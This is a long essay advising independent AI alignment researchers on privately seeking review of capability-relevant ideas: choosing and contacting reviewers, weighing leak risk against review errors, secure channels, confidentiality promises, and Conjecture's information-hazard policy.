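Hubinger works at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and describes himself as its Head of Alignment Stress-Testing. His earlier employers include MIRI and OpenAI. In September 2026, his colleague Jacob Coxon resigned, saying that AI companies were gambling with people's lives. Hubinger replied that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet, according to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026).

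Christiano's position is the most complicated. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit which he still runs, according to Antena 3's *Avertismentul unui membru din conducerea OpenAI*. He had left OpenAI by the time Conjecture suggested him. In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, appointed him to its board and to the committee that oversees safety and security. He also became a non-voting observer on the company's board. He remains a senior adviser at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which evaluates advanced models, but he will recuse himself there from anything concerning OpenAI and from all model evaluations. The recusal applies only to his government work, so a stranger can't use it to decide whether to send him a draft.

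None of this suggests that either man would misuse an idea. Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, estimated a 15% risk of catastrophic loss of control over AI within three years and wrote that joining was not an endorsement of OpenAI's safety practices. Someone with those beliefs has good reason to keep a dangerous training method quiet. But a conflict of interest can affect honest people. A reviewer who has read about a better training method can't forget it before the next meeting with colleagues who train models. If the reviewer advises the author not to post, the reviewer's employer may become the only developer where anyone knows the method. If the reviewer advises posting, the employer can use it openly. The author can't tell whether the employer's interests influenced the advice.

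Reviewers at AI companies also have obligations to their employers. They may not be free to say that an idea is old, because the methods a company already uses can be confidential. Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'*, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October 2026, accusing them of sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. OpenAI said they had mishandled sensitive information and broken its policies, while a member of Congress said the company seemed to be firing whistleblowers. Whichever description is fairer, employees at other companies will have noticed, and an author shouldn't expect them to reveal what is already known inside their companies.

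The same rules apply to an author who works at such a company. porby imagined a researcher whose employer has no use for a finding that matters for alignment, but won't release it because it might reveal future products. Any review has to start with colleagues who already have access, and the author needs permission before showing the finding to anyone else, including Wentworth.

Confidential ideas can also cause problems for a company that receives them. porby expected that some companies might regard employees who had read other people's confidential research as legally "tainted", and that this could deter people who would otherwise help. A company might worry, for example, that an outsider would later accuse it of taking an idea its own staff had developed independently. An employee may therefore decline to read a draft for reasons unrelated to its merits.

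An author should look up a reviewer's current employer, board seats and advisory posts instead of relying on a list from a few years ago. If the idea could directly improve a model, the author should first ask someone outside the companies that train the largest models, though this person may know less about what those companies have already tried.

### How many people to ask

Conjecture limited access to secrets because, as it put it, "trust does not scale". It calculated that if each of 30 people has a 99% chance of keeping all of the company's secrets, the chance that everyone does is 0.99^30, or 74%. At 95% the figure drops to 21%, and at 90% to 4%. The company concluded that anything it told all its staff would get out.

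These rates are hypothetical, and nobody needs 30 reviewers, but the same arithmetic applies to a few. A second reviewer can catch the first one's mistake, but is also one more person who knows the idea.

An illustration with invented numbers shows the size of the trade-off. Suppose the idea really is dangerous, each reviewer wrongly approves it 20% of the time, and each leaks it 5% of the time. The author follows the majority, and everyone's mistakes and leaks are independent. With three reviewers, the majority is wrong if exactly two are wrong or all three are:

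3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 0.104,

or 10.4%. The chance that at least one of the three leaks is 1 − 0.95³, or 14.3%. The last column below gives the chance that the idea gets out by either route, which is one minus the chance that the majority is right and nobody leaks.

| Reviewers | Majority wrongly approves | At least one leaks | Idea gets out either way |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 5% | 24.0% |
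| 3 | 10.4% | 14.3% | 23.2% |
| 5 | 5.8% | 22.6% | 27.1% |

Three reviewers are barely better than one, and five are worse than either. But if each reviewer has only a 1% chance of leaking, the totals for one, three and five reviewers become 21%, 13% and 10%, which makes five the best of the three options. On these assumptions, five reviewers are better than three only if each has less than about a 2.5% chance of leaking. An author who can't be that confident in the reviewers does better with a small group.

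The last column overstates the harm from leaks because it treats one careless conversation as a public post. If a leak does half as much damage as a post on average, three reviewers and five are about equally good, and both are clearly better than one. Reviewers are also less likely to leak an idea if they only have to keep it secret until the author posts it than if the author may never publish it. Conjecture pointed out that a secret is easier to keep for a month than for ten years.

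The table also overstates the benefit of large groups, because it assumes that reviewers make mistakes independently. Suppose that 10% of dangerous ideas are dangerous in a way that nobody in the author's circle would notice, so every reviewer approves them. Each reviewer still errs 20% of the time overall, but half of those errors are now shared. Majority error falls from 20% with one reviewer to 13.1% with three and 11.0% with five, and no number of reviewers from that circle can push it below 10%. The risk of a leak rises with group size as before. The chance that a dangerous idea gets out, through mistaken approval or a leak, is then 24% with one reviewer, 25.5% with three and 31% with five, so one reviewer is the best choice.

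Reviewers in a field this small are quite likely to make the same mistakes. All four of Conjecture's suggested approvers had commented on the draft of its policy. Hubinger had worked at MIRI, which Yudkowsky co-founded, and at OpenAI, where Christiano had led alignment research. The four disagree about a great deal, so they won't share every error, but with this much common history their opinions aren't fully independent. People who are very worried about AI may also all tend to advise silence, and so make the same mistake about harmless ideas. An author who wants a second reviewer should look for someone with a different background, such as an engineer if the first was a theorist.

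Asking people in turn reduces exposure further. An author can consult two reviewers and go to a third only if they disagree. With the original numbers and independent errors, the two disagree 32% of the time. The final answer is wrong exactly as often as with three reviewers from the start, because a third vote can't overturn two that match. But the chance of a leak drops from 14.3% to 11.2%, and the chance that the idea gets out through either a leak or a wrong answer drops from 23.2% to 20.3%, which is lower than in any row of the table. The review can take longer, since the third reviewer starts only after the others have answered.

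The first reviewer can also help choose the second. At Conjecture, anyone who wanted to share a secret with another person had to tell everybody who already knew it and give them a chance to object. The company's coordinator could veto the addition even if the whole team agreed, but only if the coordinator had private information about why that person was a bad choice. An independent author has no coordinator but can still ask the first reviewer whether there is any reason not to consult a particular person. A reviewer who has been in the field for years may know that this person talks too freely or is about to join an AI company.

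How many approvals an author requires matters as much as how many people they ask. If a strong majority of a five-person panel means four approvals, the panel wrongly approves a dangerous idea only 0.7% of the time, compared with 5.8% under a simple majority. But if each reviewer also wrongly objects to a harmless idea 20% of the time, requiring four approvals blocks 26% of harmless ideas, compared with 5.8% under a simple majority. A strict rule therefore makes more sense for an idea that could do great damage and whose publication would achieve little than for an ordinary alignment result.

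For most ideas, one well-chosen reviewer is enough. A second is worthwhile when the stakes are high or the first is unsure, and a third when the first two disagree. The exact percentages aren't very reliable. The main reason to ask so few people is that each extra reviewer tends to help less than the one before but adds about the same risk of a leak.

### Authors without contacts

All this assumes that the author knows suitable people. porby advised the newcomer to consider first whether the work is sensitive at all. If it is safe, or already very well known, asking around in public is fine. If it is questionable and obscure, one option is not to pursue it, and porby had dropped a few lines of research for that reason.

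For people who carry on, porby suggested getting to know others in the field through organised programmes such as Refine, AI Safety Camp and SERI MATS. In 2022 these gave newcomers mentors or collaborators, but some may no longer accept applicants. A programme takes months, so it is a poor way to get one idea reviewed, but it lets the author see how people handle confidences before having anything dangerous to tell them. An author with a grant can also try talking to someone at the organisation that awarded it, who may know the field well even if they can't judge the idea.

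porby's quickest suggestion was to write to strangers. Many will answer a message or email if the sender is polite, isn't pushy and doesn't ask for much. Newcomers often assume that a busy researcher won't want to hear from them, and porby thought they "might as well" let the researcher make that decision. porby had only recently received a first grant and claimed no authority, but was willing to answer occasional questions too. (porby also wondered about a public register of people willing to do this.)

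This advice is sensible for ordinary research questions but needs some adjustment for a dangerous idea. Suppose an author emails the details to five strangers and none of them replies. If each has a 5% chance of leaking, the author has run the same 22.6% risk as if all five had reviewed the idea, but has received no opinions. It is better to ask first whether each person is willing to look at something confidential, and to send the idea only to those who agree.

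The reader from Lightcone also suggested that Conjecture ask people to commit in advance to voting within, say, a month of a request, because Lightcone's working assumption was that outside parties would always be too slow. A lone author can rarely arrange this, but someone who has already agreed to look at a draft is more likely to answer than a stranger who receives it unasked.

The advice is less consistent when the worry is about somebody else's work. One LessWrong user asked what to do about an alarming capabilities paper whose method ran on personal computers. The user had found it through a discussion group and thought the group's members would happily use it to gain power. The user was inclined to share a draft post with a few people who ought to know, and received several conflicting answers.

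One reply advised everyone to have a trusted confidant and talk to that person before doing anything else, because nobody thinks well about such questions alone. It also advised erring strongly towards doing nothing where the unilateralist's curse might apply. Another recommended posting about the paper on LessWrong and mentioning it in comments on related articles, because this would inform people who care about safety while doing little to popularise it among capabilities researchers. A third suggested emailing Anthropic, whose staff shouldn't say much in return but should at least indicate that they understood. If they didn't, the user should try the next friendliest group of practical alignment researchers, and continue down the list until telling one more person would do more harm than good.

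A confidant seems the best person to ask first. This person doesn't have to be an expert, since an author can get help choosing a reviewer without describing the method. Posting on LessWrong makes some sense for a paper that is already circulating, but the user worried that even this would create an attention hazard, because some people may have seen the paper without realising how powerful it is. Posting an author's own unpublished idea there would defeat the purpose, since review is supposed to happen before posting.

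The suggestion to email Anthropic includes a good test, which is whether the recipient shows they understand the problem. But the people there who best understand a training method may work alongside people who could use it. Going down a list has the same weakness as emailing five strangers, because everyone who doesn't reply still has the paper. Another participant more cautiously advised telling one or two people who work directly on safety. That would probably have been enough, because the user later said the paper had turned out to be minor, though the approach still looked promising.

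## Sending the idea without spreading it

The first message to a possible reviewer should ask for permission to send the idea and leave out the idea itself. Nobody seems to have published a full procedure for a lone author, but most of one follows from Conjecture's policy and from LessWrong discussions about how people keep secrets:

1. Ask whether the person is willing to hear a confidential idea.
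2. Say what type of idea it is and what harm it might do, without giving the method.
3. Agree who else may know, and until when.
4. Send the smallest version that lets the person judge it.
5. Ask specific questions.
6. Write down who knows.

The third step has to come before the fourth because an author has little to bargain with once the other person knows the idea. In *Sharing information about Lightcone Infrastructure* (2025), Mikhail Samin described telling Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone, something while discussing plans for an event, assuming that Habryka wouldn't use it adversarially. By Habryka's account, he answered the request not to use it with "lol, no" and then spent an hour or two explaining what he would and wouldn't do. They seem to have been negotiating over something Habryka already knew.

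### A first message and some questions

The first three steps fit into one message. porby's fictional researcher, whose training trick improves both alignment benchmarks and raw performance, might write:

> Hello. I'm an independent researcher studying how models behave on inputs unlike their training data. I've found a training method that I think could help alignment, but it also seems to make models more capable, so I haven't posted it. Would you be willing to read a page about it in confidence and tell me whether you think I should? I'd ask you not to pass it on, use it or put it into an AI assistant for three months, unless I post it first. If you think it's dangerous, I hope you'd keep it quiet for longer. Nobody else has seen it. If you'd rather not read it, or your job makes this awkward, you can say so and I won't send anything.

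The message leaves out the most exciting fact, that a two-billion-parameter model now beats one of OpenAI's. The recipient would learn from that result that there is something well worth looking for, even if they declined to read the page.

Three months is short for a secret that might matter for years, but people accept short promises more readily. In a 2020 LessWrong discussion of confidentiality, Ben Pace said he was much more likely to accept a secret for three months than for four years or permanently. The time limit is also less risky than it may seem, because a reviewer who decides the trick is dangerous has their own reason to stay quiet afterwards. The limit mainly frees reviewers who think the trick is harmless. They could be wrong, so with a trick this alarming, the author might ask for a year and accept more refusals.

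If the reviewer agrees, the author sends a page that gives the size of the model, the measured gain and a description of the method in words. The page shouldn't include code or trained weights. The reviewer can judge whether the method is new without them, and anyone else who got hold of them could skip most of the work of reproducing it. The author can also send the page in two stages, starting with only the general type of method (a change to the training data, say, or to how the network updates itself), which is sometimes enough for the reviewer to say that it's already common practice.

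But if the version is too vague, the reviewer can only guess. And some ideas can't be shared in part. For example, nobody could have asked for a useful opinion on "let's think step by step" without revealing the whole trick.

The questions should make it clear that the author wants advice on posting. For this trick they could be:

1. Do you know of this method already, or of anything close to it?
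2. Would you expect the gain to survive in a model a hundred times larger?
3. If I posted a full description, how long would a competent team with AI agents need to reproduce the result?
4. Could I post what I learned about unusual inputs and leave out the part that improves raw performance?
5. Does anyone working on safety need to know the method itself?
6. Would you post it, and what would change your mind?
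7. Is there anyone I should avoid showing it to?

The author should add that "I can't answer that" is an acceptable reply to any of these questions. A reviewer at an AI company may have to reply that way to the first one, and the author shouldn't take it as a hint either way.

### Which channel to use

LessWrong's messages and drafts are convenient, but their privacy depends largely on the staff's good behaviour. Anyone on the site's core team has database credentials and could read a private message or draft without a colleague's approval, and there is no tamper-proof log of who has looked at what. The team say they don't look at messages without permission unless somebody complains of spam or harassment, which has happened extremely rarely, and that they don't read drafts that were never published. They do see posts that an author published and then turned back into drafts. A developer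 tracing an error also sometimes comes across a draft, and tries not to read it.

A newer worry is that outsiders could break into the site where an idea is shared privately. RobertM, a LessWrong administrator, wrote *Do not be surprised if LessWrong gets hacked* in April 2026, the day after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model that had found many security flaws in software. He asked users not to put highly sensitive information in drafts or messages. LessWrong's small team treats some data as "private in a social sense" but doesn't claim to store secrets securely. A breach could expose messages, drafts, deleted comments and earlier revisions of published posts. If an author cuts a dangerous paragraph just before posting, it may still be in the database.

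Users generally can't have this data erased. RobertM estimated that deleting it reliably, including from backups, would take many months of engineering. In a compelling case, the staff may agree to delete a long-standing user's messages after giving the others in the conversation time to save copies.

He also gave reasons not to panic. He thought criminals who broke in would probably scan the database for things like passwords and payment keys, and that well under half of breaches lead to data circulating publicly in any meaningful sense. One commenter found this too complacent and wanted the site to email people their old messages and then delete them. A member of the team replied that the chance of somebody publishing everyone's messages was below 5%. That guess doesn't cover an attacker interested in AI research, who could search the database for drafts on training methods without publishing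 anything.

The main alternatives compare as follows.

| Channel | Who else might read it | What it leaves behind |
|---|---|---|
| LessWrong message | Staff with database access, or anyone who breaks in | A copy that the site normally keeps |
| Shared LessWrong draft | The same people, plus anyone with the link if the author allows link sharing | The draft and its saved revisions |
| Google document | Anyone with access to it, and Google, which stores it | Earlier versions of the text |
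| End-to-end encrypted chat | Nobody between the two devices | Copies on both devices until somebody deletes them |
| Conversation | Anyone within earshot | Memories, notes and any recording |

A LessWrong message is fine for the opening request, which doesn't describe the method. An encrypted chat such as Signal is probably the best choice for sending the page, because it takes a minute to set up and the company that runs it can't read the messages. It doesn't stop the reviewer from copying the text.

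A shared draft suits an idea that the author expects to post anyway. The author can invite people by username and let them comment without editing, though it is wise to send a separate message saying what kind of feedback they want. According to *New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)*, the editor that LessWrong introduced in early 2026 automatically saves new drafts to the site as the author types. Typing a paragraph just to see how it looks therefore stores it there. Authors can also publish a draft by mistake, as one user did before asking for an extra confirmation step.

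Conjecture's default for secret and private projects was to share information verbally and keep it out of messages and documents where possible. The company granted that writing is more useful, because it is easier to process and many people can read the same text. But writing leaves traces, often automatically and without anybody noticing. When staff had to share a document with another organisation, they were to send a view-only version, so that the recipient couldn't open the file's history, and to give access to specific people instead of anyone with the link. The company warned particularly about Google documents, where deleted passages remain in the version history.

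A lone author can follow the rule about history by pasting the final text into a new document. The rule about speech is harder to follow, because few people can judge an equation they have only heard. It seems best to send the page and discuss it on a call, after checking that the meeting software isn't making a transcript.

### Conjecture's levels and access list

The three levels in Conjecture's *Information Hazard Policy* (2022) determined who could know about a project:

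- **Secret:** only the specific people on a written list, who could include outsiders.
- **Private:** a loosely defined group, such as everyone at Conjecture or everyone at another alignment organisation.
- **Public:** everyone. The policy counted anything on LessWrong or the Alignment Forum as public, and permanently so.

The company told staff to use the private level sparingly because its boundaries were vague. An idea under review should be secret in this sense. If an author tells a reviewer that "people at your organisation" may see it, the author doesn't know how many people that includes or who will join next month.

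At Conjecture, every secret or private project had an access document listing who knew about it. Anything connected with a secret stayed secret unless everyone who knew it had agreed in writing that a particular fact could be shared. People who left a project were kept on a separate list because they still knew about it. Conjecture acknowledged that the document was itself a minor security risk, but considered it important for coordination.

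It also preferred to keep one secret for a whole project instead of a separate secret for each insight, because people can keep track of one secret more easily than a hundred. The drawback is that some harmless material becomes secret too.

An author's own access list only needs to record, for each person, the date, what they received, how the author sent it, what they agreed to and when the agreement ends. It shouldn't describe the method, and it should be kept separate from the draft. If the idea leaks, the author can use the list to see whom to ask. More often, the list will remind the author to tell reviewers after posting that they are free to talk about the idea.

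### How far to rely on a promise

Conjecture could dismiss an employee who deliberately leaked, and it asked staff to sign nondisclosure agreements. An independent author usually has only the reviewer's promise to keep the idea private, and people mean quite different things by that promise.

In *Can you keep this confidential?* (2020), the LessWrong user Raemon complained that some people treat a secret as a serious oath, while others just avoid mentioning it until some controversy has passed. He also complained that people ask for secrecy in a tone that makes it awkward to refuse, or announce that something is confidential and then say it without waiting for the listener to agree. Almost nobody, he wrote, reports a track record, such as having received ten secrets and leaked two. Raemon admitted leaking at least one important piece of private information in recent years, and regarded keeping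 secrets as a skill he had had to practise.

He suggested asking three questions first: can you keep a secret, how do you know, and what exactly do you mean by a secret? The first is nearly useless alone because, according to *The right answer to "Can you keep a secret?"*, everybody knows that the right answer is "yes", whatever their actual policy. When Raemon gave a talk on the subject, Wentworth pointed out a problem with the second question. Part of keeping a secret is hiding that it exists, which makes it hard to show that you have kept secrets before. Raemon mainly suggested that people discuss what they each mean by secrecy before any particular secret comes up. Pace noted that people can check one another with small secrets, since outsiders seldom learn how somebody handled a large one.

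Raemon was candid about what he offered by default. He would try a little to keep the secret's "R0" below one, and anything stricter was a favour. R0 is a term from epidemiology. Here it means the average number of new people whom each person who knows the secret goes on to tell. Below one, the secret eventually stops spreading, but it can reach a fair number of people first. If everyone who hears it tells R others on average, then one reviewer leads to an expected total of

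1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1/(1 − R)

people who know, including the reviewer. With R = 0.5 the total is two, and with R = 0.9 it is ten. Both satisfy the default promise. Ten people may be perfectly acceptable for gossip, but they are far too many for a trick that could make models stronger, so the author has to ask for the favour explicitly.

Another participant in the discussion, ricraz, said that when he asked people to keep something secret, it was mostly a social nicety and the information was rarely crucial. This is probably true of most people, and it explains why a reviewer may not take "please keep this confidential" very seriously. The request in the sample message works better because it names the acts to avoid. A commenter on Raemon's post suggested that the listener should be explicit too. In the commenter's script, the listener first warns that if the secret turns out to concern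 a third party, they will try to ask before passing it on but might have to use their own judgement in an emergency. The listener then asks whether the speaker still wants to go ahead. An author who hears such a condition may well decide not to send the idea, but they learn more from it than from a quick yes.

### What the recipient owes

A reviewer who accepts the terms should not share the idea or try it out. They should say at once if they already knew it. If they accidentally reveal any of it, they should tell the author before going back to the people who heard. Conjecture told its staff to consult the project lead and the company's coordinator first in such cases, because the right response depends heavily on the context. The company promised to be lenient about honest mistakes so that employees would report them quickly, and an author would be sensible to do the same.

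In *Don’t Share Information Exfohazardous on Others’ AI-Risk Models* (2023), Thane Ruthenis argued that a reviewer should keep an idea private even if they think the author's worry is silly. Alignment researchers have very different views of where the danger comes from, and nobody knows whose is closest to the truth. If each of them feels free to repeat whatever looks harmless on their own view, either the dangerous ideas will get out along with the rest, or people will stop confiding in anyone who disagrees with them. A general policy of respecting other people's fears avoids both outcomes.

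One reader said this was standard for any secret. Ruthenis mostly agreed but thought exfohazards needed a separate rule. People accept that a friend can decide who hears a personal secret. But whether an exfohazard is dangerous is a question of fact, so a listener who thinks it is harmless may feel there is no secret to keep.

Taken literally, the policy would let a stranger forbid all talk of birds by declaring birds an exfohazard. Ruthenis therefore added an exception that lets people discuss an idea if they already knew it or later find it through their own research. Hearing a secret then never makes people more likely to spread it, so they are mostly safe to tell. He wrote "mostly" because listeners might use the idea in their own work. They might also drift half-consciously into research that leads them back to it, then believe they found it independently.

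The main objection was that the most cautious person could stop everyone else from sharing an idea. On this reading, if Alice told someone about her research and Bob, who had nothing to do with it, considered it dangerous, the listener would have to keep quiet. The reader who objected called this a terrible policy, since some people think nearly everything is an exfohazard. Leake answered that only Alice's opinion counts, because she told the listener, and Ruthenis confirmed that he had meant this. The reader accepted the narrower rule but thought it added little to the ordinary duty to keep quiet when the person who told you would want you to.

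This reply deals with Bob but only partly solves the problem. A very cautious Alice can still silence anyone she talks to about any idea they hadn't already had, however trivial. The restrictions add up for a reviewer, who may see many drafts. One participant in Raemon's discussion pointed out that somebody with ten or a hundred small secrets has to check every sentence against all of them, which eventually makes it hard to think clearly. Reviewers can protect themselves by refusing to listen, which is another reason to ask first.

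A time limit on secrecy also helps. One commenter proposed that somebody who would have discovered an idea alone within a week should have to keep it secret only for that week, but wasn't sure this would work in practice. Under a later, more precise version, a listener must not share the idea before the date they would otherwise have known it. The listener has to estimate that date, though, and people easily convince themselves that they were about to think of something. An author and reviewer can avoid having to estimate by agreeing on a fixed date at the start.

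### AI assistants

A commercial AI assistant is a strange first place to check whether a capabilities insight resembles published work. It can answer within seconds and saves a busy researcher's time, but asking it sends the method to the servers of a company that is usually also building stronger models. An employee may never read the method, but no particular person has promised to keep it private, as a reviewer would have.

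Before pasting anything, the author should read the provider's current terms for their type of account. They need to know whether the company trains models on conversations, when its staff or contractors may read them, and how long it keeps them after deletion. The answers may differ between personal and business accounts, or change if the author presses a feedback button. If any answer is unclear, the author can instead run an openly released model on their own computer, without an internet connection.

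LessWrong's newer features make it easy to share a draft with an AI assistant by accident or without much thought. According to *New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)*, an author can let an AI agent read and edit a draft by making it editable to anyone with the link and giving the agent that link. Conjecture told its staff to avoid this kind of open link, and sharing it with the agent also gives it to the agent's provider. If the link only allows comments, the agent can't rewrite the text but can still read it. The site also has its own language model chat features, and *Do not be surprised if LessWrong gets hacked* lists the messages users send through them among the data a breach could expose.

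The reviewer may use an assistant too, perhaps just to summarise a long draft, so the sample message mentions this. An author who developed the trick with an AI coding tool may have sent the provider the working code weeks before thinking about confidentiality. In that case, the provider belongs on the access list, and the claim that "nobody else has seen it" needs qualifying.

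## How often ideas were reviewed, and how long it took

Once a reviewer has the idea, the author has to wait, and nobody seems to have published figures showing how long. Nobody seems to know how often review happens either, whether as a share of all posts or as a share of the risky ideas that authors have had. What exists is a few accounts from organisations, one person's rule of thumb about waiting for outsiders, and an old survey about a related practice. (porby also ran an informal poll of potential coordinators, but that isn't a count of reviews.)

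### Why there is no count

An author whose idea is approved has no particular reason to mention the review when posting, and an author who accepts a reviewer's objection doesn't post at all. Suppose reviewers look at 100 ideas and approve 80, and one in ten of the approved authors mentions having asked. Somebody searching the forum would find eight reviews, all favourable. They would find the same eight posts if only eight authors had ever asked and every reviewer had said yes.

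Waiting times would be misleading too. Suppose ten authors write to reviewers. Three get an answer in two days, two wait forty days for an answer, and five never hear back. If everyone who got an answer reported how long it took, the median would be two days, but the next author to ask would have only an even chance of getting any answer.

Authors often end a post by thanking people for comments on the draft, but a reader can't tell from this whether those people thought about capabilities or only corrected the math. A useful record would give the date of the request, the question asked, how long the reviewer took and the answer. Nobody seems to have published a record with all four.

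Organisations have another reason not to publish totals. Conjecture told its staff that, ideally, nobody should know how many secret projects existed unless they needed to, and a yearly count of reviews would partly reveal that number. One reader asked the company for a follow-up in about six months, but acknowledged that it might be hard to provide one without leaking something. The company planned to discuss the policy every quarter, but in a team meeting.

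AI companies may be withholding much more. Tan (2026) guessed that they probably have an "internal warehouse" of alignment research that they can never publish because it is too closely tied to secrets about how they train their models. He thought this might explain why an Anthropic post about shaping Claude's motivations gave so little detail. This is speculation, and outsiders can't check it. Even if he is right, the companies may be withholding the research to protect their products rather than because a reviewer advised it.

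An individual reviewer could fairly safely publish totals, such as "I read fourteen drafts this year, usually replied within nine days and advised against posting three", because they would reveal almost nothing about any of the ideas. Raemon complained that hardly anyone reports a track record of keeping secrets, and hardly anyone seems to report one for reviewing drafts either.

### What EleutherAI and Conjecture reported

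Connor Leahy has described handling these ideas in practice, but without giving numbers. He helped found EleutherAI, an open community that trains and releases language models, and later ran Conjecture, where he was the coordinator with access to every secret. Before Conjecture had written its policy, a reader asked about its plan not to release models by default. Leahy replied on the company's behalf that EleutherAI had struggled with infohazards, which he thought were tricky to handle in any public, open-source community.

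He also said the community had done an "astoundingly good job" of not pushing every interesting discovery it made. Its members apparently showed restraint with some discoveries, but he didn't say how many, who decided or how long the decisions took. He mentioned no outside reviewer. Not pushing a discovery is also weaker than keeping it private, because people can still read about it in a public channel even if nobody promotes it.

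Some of the restraint came earlier, when people chose what to work on. Leahy said that EleutherAI generally picked projects its members thought were good to do in public, and that it wouldn't release a model more capable than the best existing ones. Such choices can prevent a dangerous release without anyone reviewing a finished idea, so a count of reviews wouldn't include them.

He concluded that the default matters most, because people who don't share their work immediately have time to decide whether to. He thought serious alignment work on current methods was almost guaranteed to turn up ideas that increase capabilities. Conjecture therefore planned to ask outside alignment researchers whether to publish "each piece of work".

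The policy that followed in July 2022 seems narrower. It listed outside approval among the rules for making a private project public, so a project that began as public may not have needed it. Conjecture later published research on how language models work internally, but this doesn't show that it consulted outsiders first.

It isn't clear whether Conjecture ever had a list of approvers to consult. In August 2026, the policy on its website still had a note saying that the company was contacting people and would add them once they confirmed, followed by the same four names as examples. Probably nobody has edited the page since 2022, because it also still has a promise to return to another rule after some months of trying it out, so the note is only weak evidence that the list stayed empty. The company could have filled the list in its internal copy, and it had some reason to keep the names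 private, since anyone who wanted its secrets would otherwise know whom to approach. There is no public sign that any of the four ever voted on a project.

### A survey of machine-learning researchers

There is better evidence that researchers outside alignment liked the idea of review, at least in 2019. That autumn, Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, emailed a survey to 3,030 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, and 524 (17%) completed at least part of it. When asked whether research institutions should practise pre-publication review, 20% strongly agreed and 39% somewhat agreed.

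The 59% total is weak evidence about private review of capabilities insights. The question was about a strong norm or policy of seriously discussing "the ethical implications of publication", which could include surveillance or racial bias. A respondent could support that without worrying about making AI more powerful. The question was also about institutions, and agreeing that they should review work is easier than sending one's own draft to somebody who may object.

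Other answers suggest that many respondents would have resisted keeping a whole idea private. Zhang and colleagues found that 84% thought researchers must share a high-level description of their methods every time, while only 22% said the same of the trained model. For a capabilities insight, the high-level description may be the dangerous part, because people can use a technique like adding "let's think step by step" to a prompt without the researchers sharing a trained model.

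The paper also gives figures for two cases. NeurIPS rejected four papers on ethical grounds in 2020, after ethics advisers reviewed them. When OpenAI announced its language model GPT-2, it released only a smaller version, citing possible malicious use, and released the full version eight months later. Outsiders know these figures because the conference records every submission and OpenAI announced GPT-2 before releasing the full version, whereas an author who privately emails a reviewer creates no submission record or public announcement.

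### How days become months

The reader from Lightcone who wanted outside approvers to accept a one-month limit thought consulting them was the kind of step that people expect to take days but that takes months. The reader based this on experience rather than measurement, and asked Conjecture not to take any of the points too strongly.

The estimate is plausible because drafts spend most of the review period waiting to be read. Suppose a draft takes an hour to read, and a reviewer has two hours a month for other people's drafts. If six drafts arrived first, the reviewer won't reach the new one for three months. The author may think the reviewer is studying the idea during that time, even though the reviewer hasn't opened the message.

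Panels make this worse. Suppose there are four approvers, three of whom have to reply before there can be a strong majority, and each has an independent 60% chance of replying within a month. The chance that at least three do is

4 × 0.6³ × 0.4 + 0.6⁴ ≈ 0.48,

or 48%, and they might still disagree. If a prior commitment raises each person's chance of replying to 90%, the figure becomes 95%. These rates are invented, but they show why the Lightcone reader wanted approvers to accept a time limit before any request arrived.

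Another way to speed up replies is to limit how many people each reviewer hears from. The LessWrong user MadHatter, who also wrote *My Mental Model of Infohazards*, proposed a chain of confidants in *Balancing Security Mindset with Collaborative Research*. Each researcher would share ideas with one more senior person they trusted, and a senior researcher would regularly listen to only two to five people. MadHatter accepted that this would make the chain long and that some important ideas would reach the top late.

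The delay depends on how many people can report to each senior researcher. In a group of 300 researchers, an idea from the bottom needs up to four steps to reach the top if five people report to each senior one, and up to eight if two do. At a week per step, that takes up to one or two months. Most ideas wouldn't have to go that far, since the first senior person could often judge them. But the senior researchers would choose whom to listen to, so a newcomer none of them had chosen would still have no one to ask.

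The Lightcone reader was also worried about delays inside Conjecture, where a coordinator had power over many projects without working on them every day. The reader suggested these targets for the coordinator's replies:

- **Sharing a private project with a particular person:** the same day, and perhaps within three hours.
- **Adding a collaborator to a secret project:** two days.
- **Changing how secret a project is:** a view within five working days, then either a refusal or a plan to make the change within two weeks of the request.

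Without such targets, the reader expected a team to find one day that a project had taken two months longer than necessary because the coordinator had always been too busy to say who could see it. The reader admitted to not knowing how many projects the coordinator handled. There is no sign that Conjecture adopted the targets.

Conjecture was less troubled by delay. In one of its example scenarios, an employee meets somebody with an idea related to a secret project and may never get another chance to talk to them. Conjecture told the employee to go through the process anyway and called the time it takes "a feature and not a bug". This makes sense when people use the time to think about whether sharing is wise, but less sense when a draft just sits in somebody's inbox.

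Delay can even make a leak more likely. The company listed long-running secret projects as a risk because people who can't discuss their work may become stressed or isolated, which makes them more likely to tell someone. A lone author waiting three months for an answer is in a similar position, but has no colleagues who already know the secret.

The targets usefully separate quick questions from slow ones, though an outside reviewer isn't obliged to answer a stranger within three hours. An author can reasonably hope to hear within a few days whether someone is willing to read a confidential page. Deciding whether to post a new training method takes more thought, so a few weeks is fairer.

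### Setting a date and a default

The easiest time to agree on a deadline is before sending the idea. porby's fictional researcher could add a few sentences to the first message:

> Could you tell me by Friday whether you're willing to look at it? If you are, I'd be grateful for your view within a month. If I don't hear from you, I'll keep the method private and ask someone else.

In the last sentence, the author states what they will do if nobody answers. This doesn't pressure the reviewer, as "I'll post it on the 30th unless you object" would, and a busy person who misses the message hasn't accidentally approved anything. If the reviewer accepts, the author can send one reminder after about two weeks and say that "I don't have time after all" is a fine answer.

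The default should depend on why the author asked for a review. If somebody could use the idea to build a stronger model without a further discovery, the author should keep it private and try another reviewer. If the worry was milder, such as drawing attention to an obscure paper, the author could post a version that leaves the paper out. An author who can't find anyone after two or three attempts has to decide alone, and can still keep the idea private.

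The standard 90-day deadline for disclosing software flaws doesn't transfer well to other kinds of dangerous information. *My Mental Model of Infohazards* (MadHatter, 2023) used it as a starting point for dangerous information in general. MadHatter would wait longer if the relevant authority engaged seriously, and use the 90 days if it refused to. When questioned, MadHatter changed this to 90 days "plus or minus a few decades".

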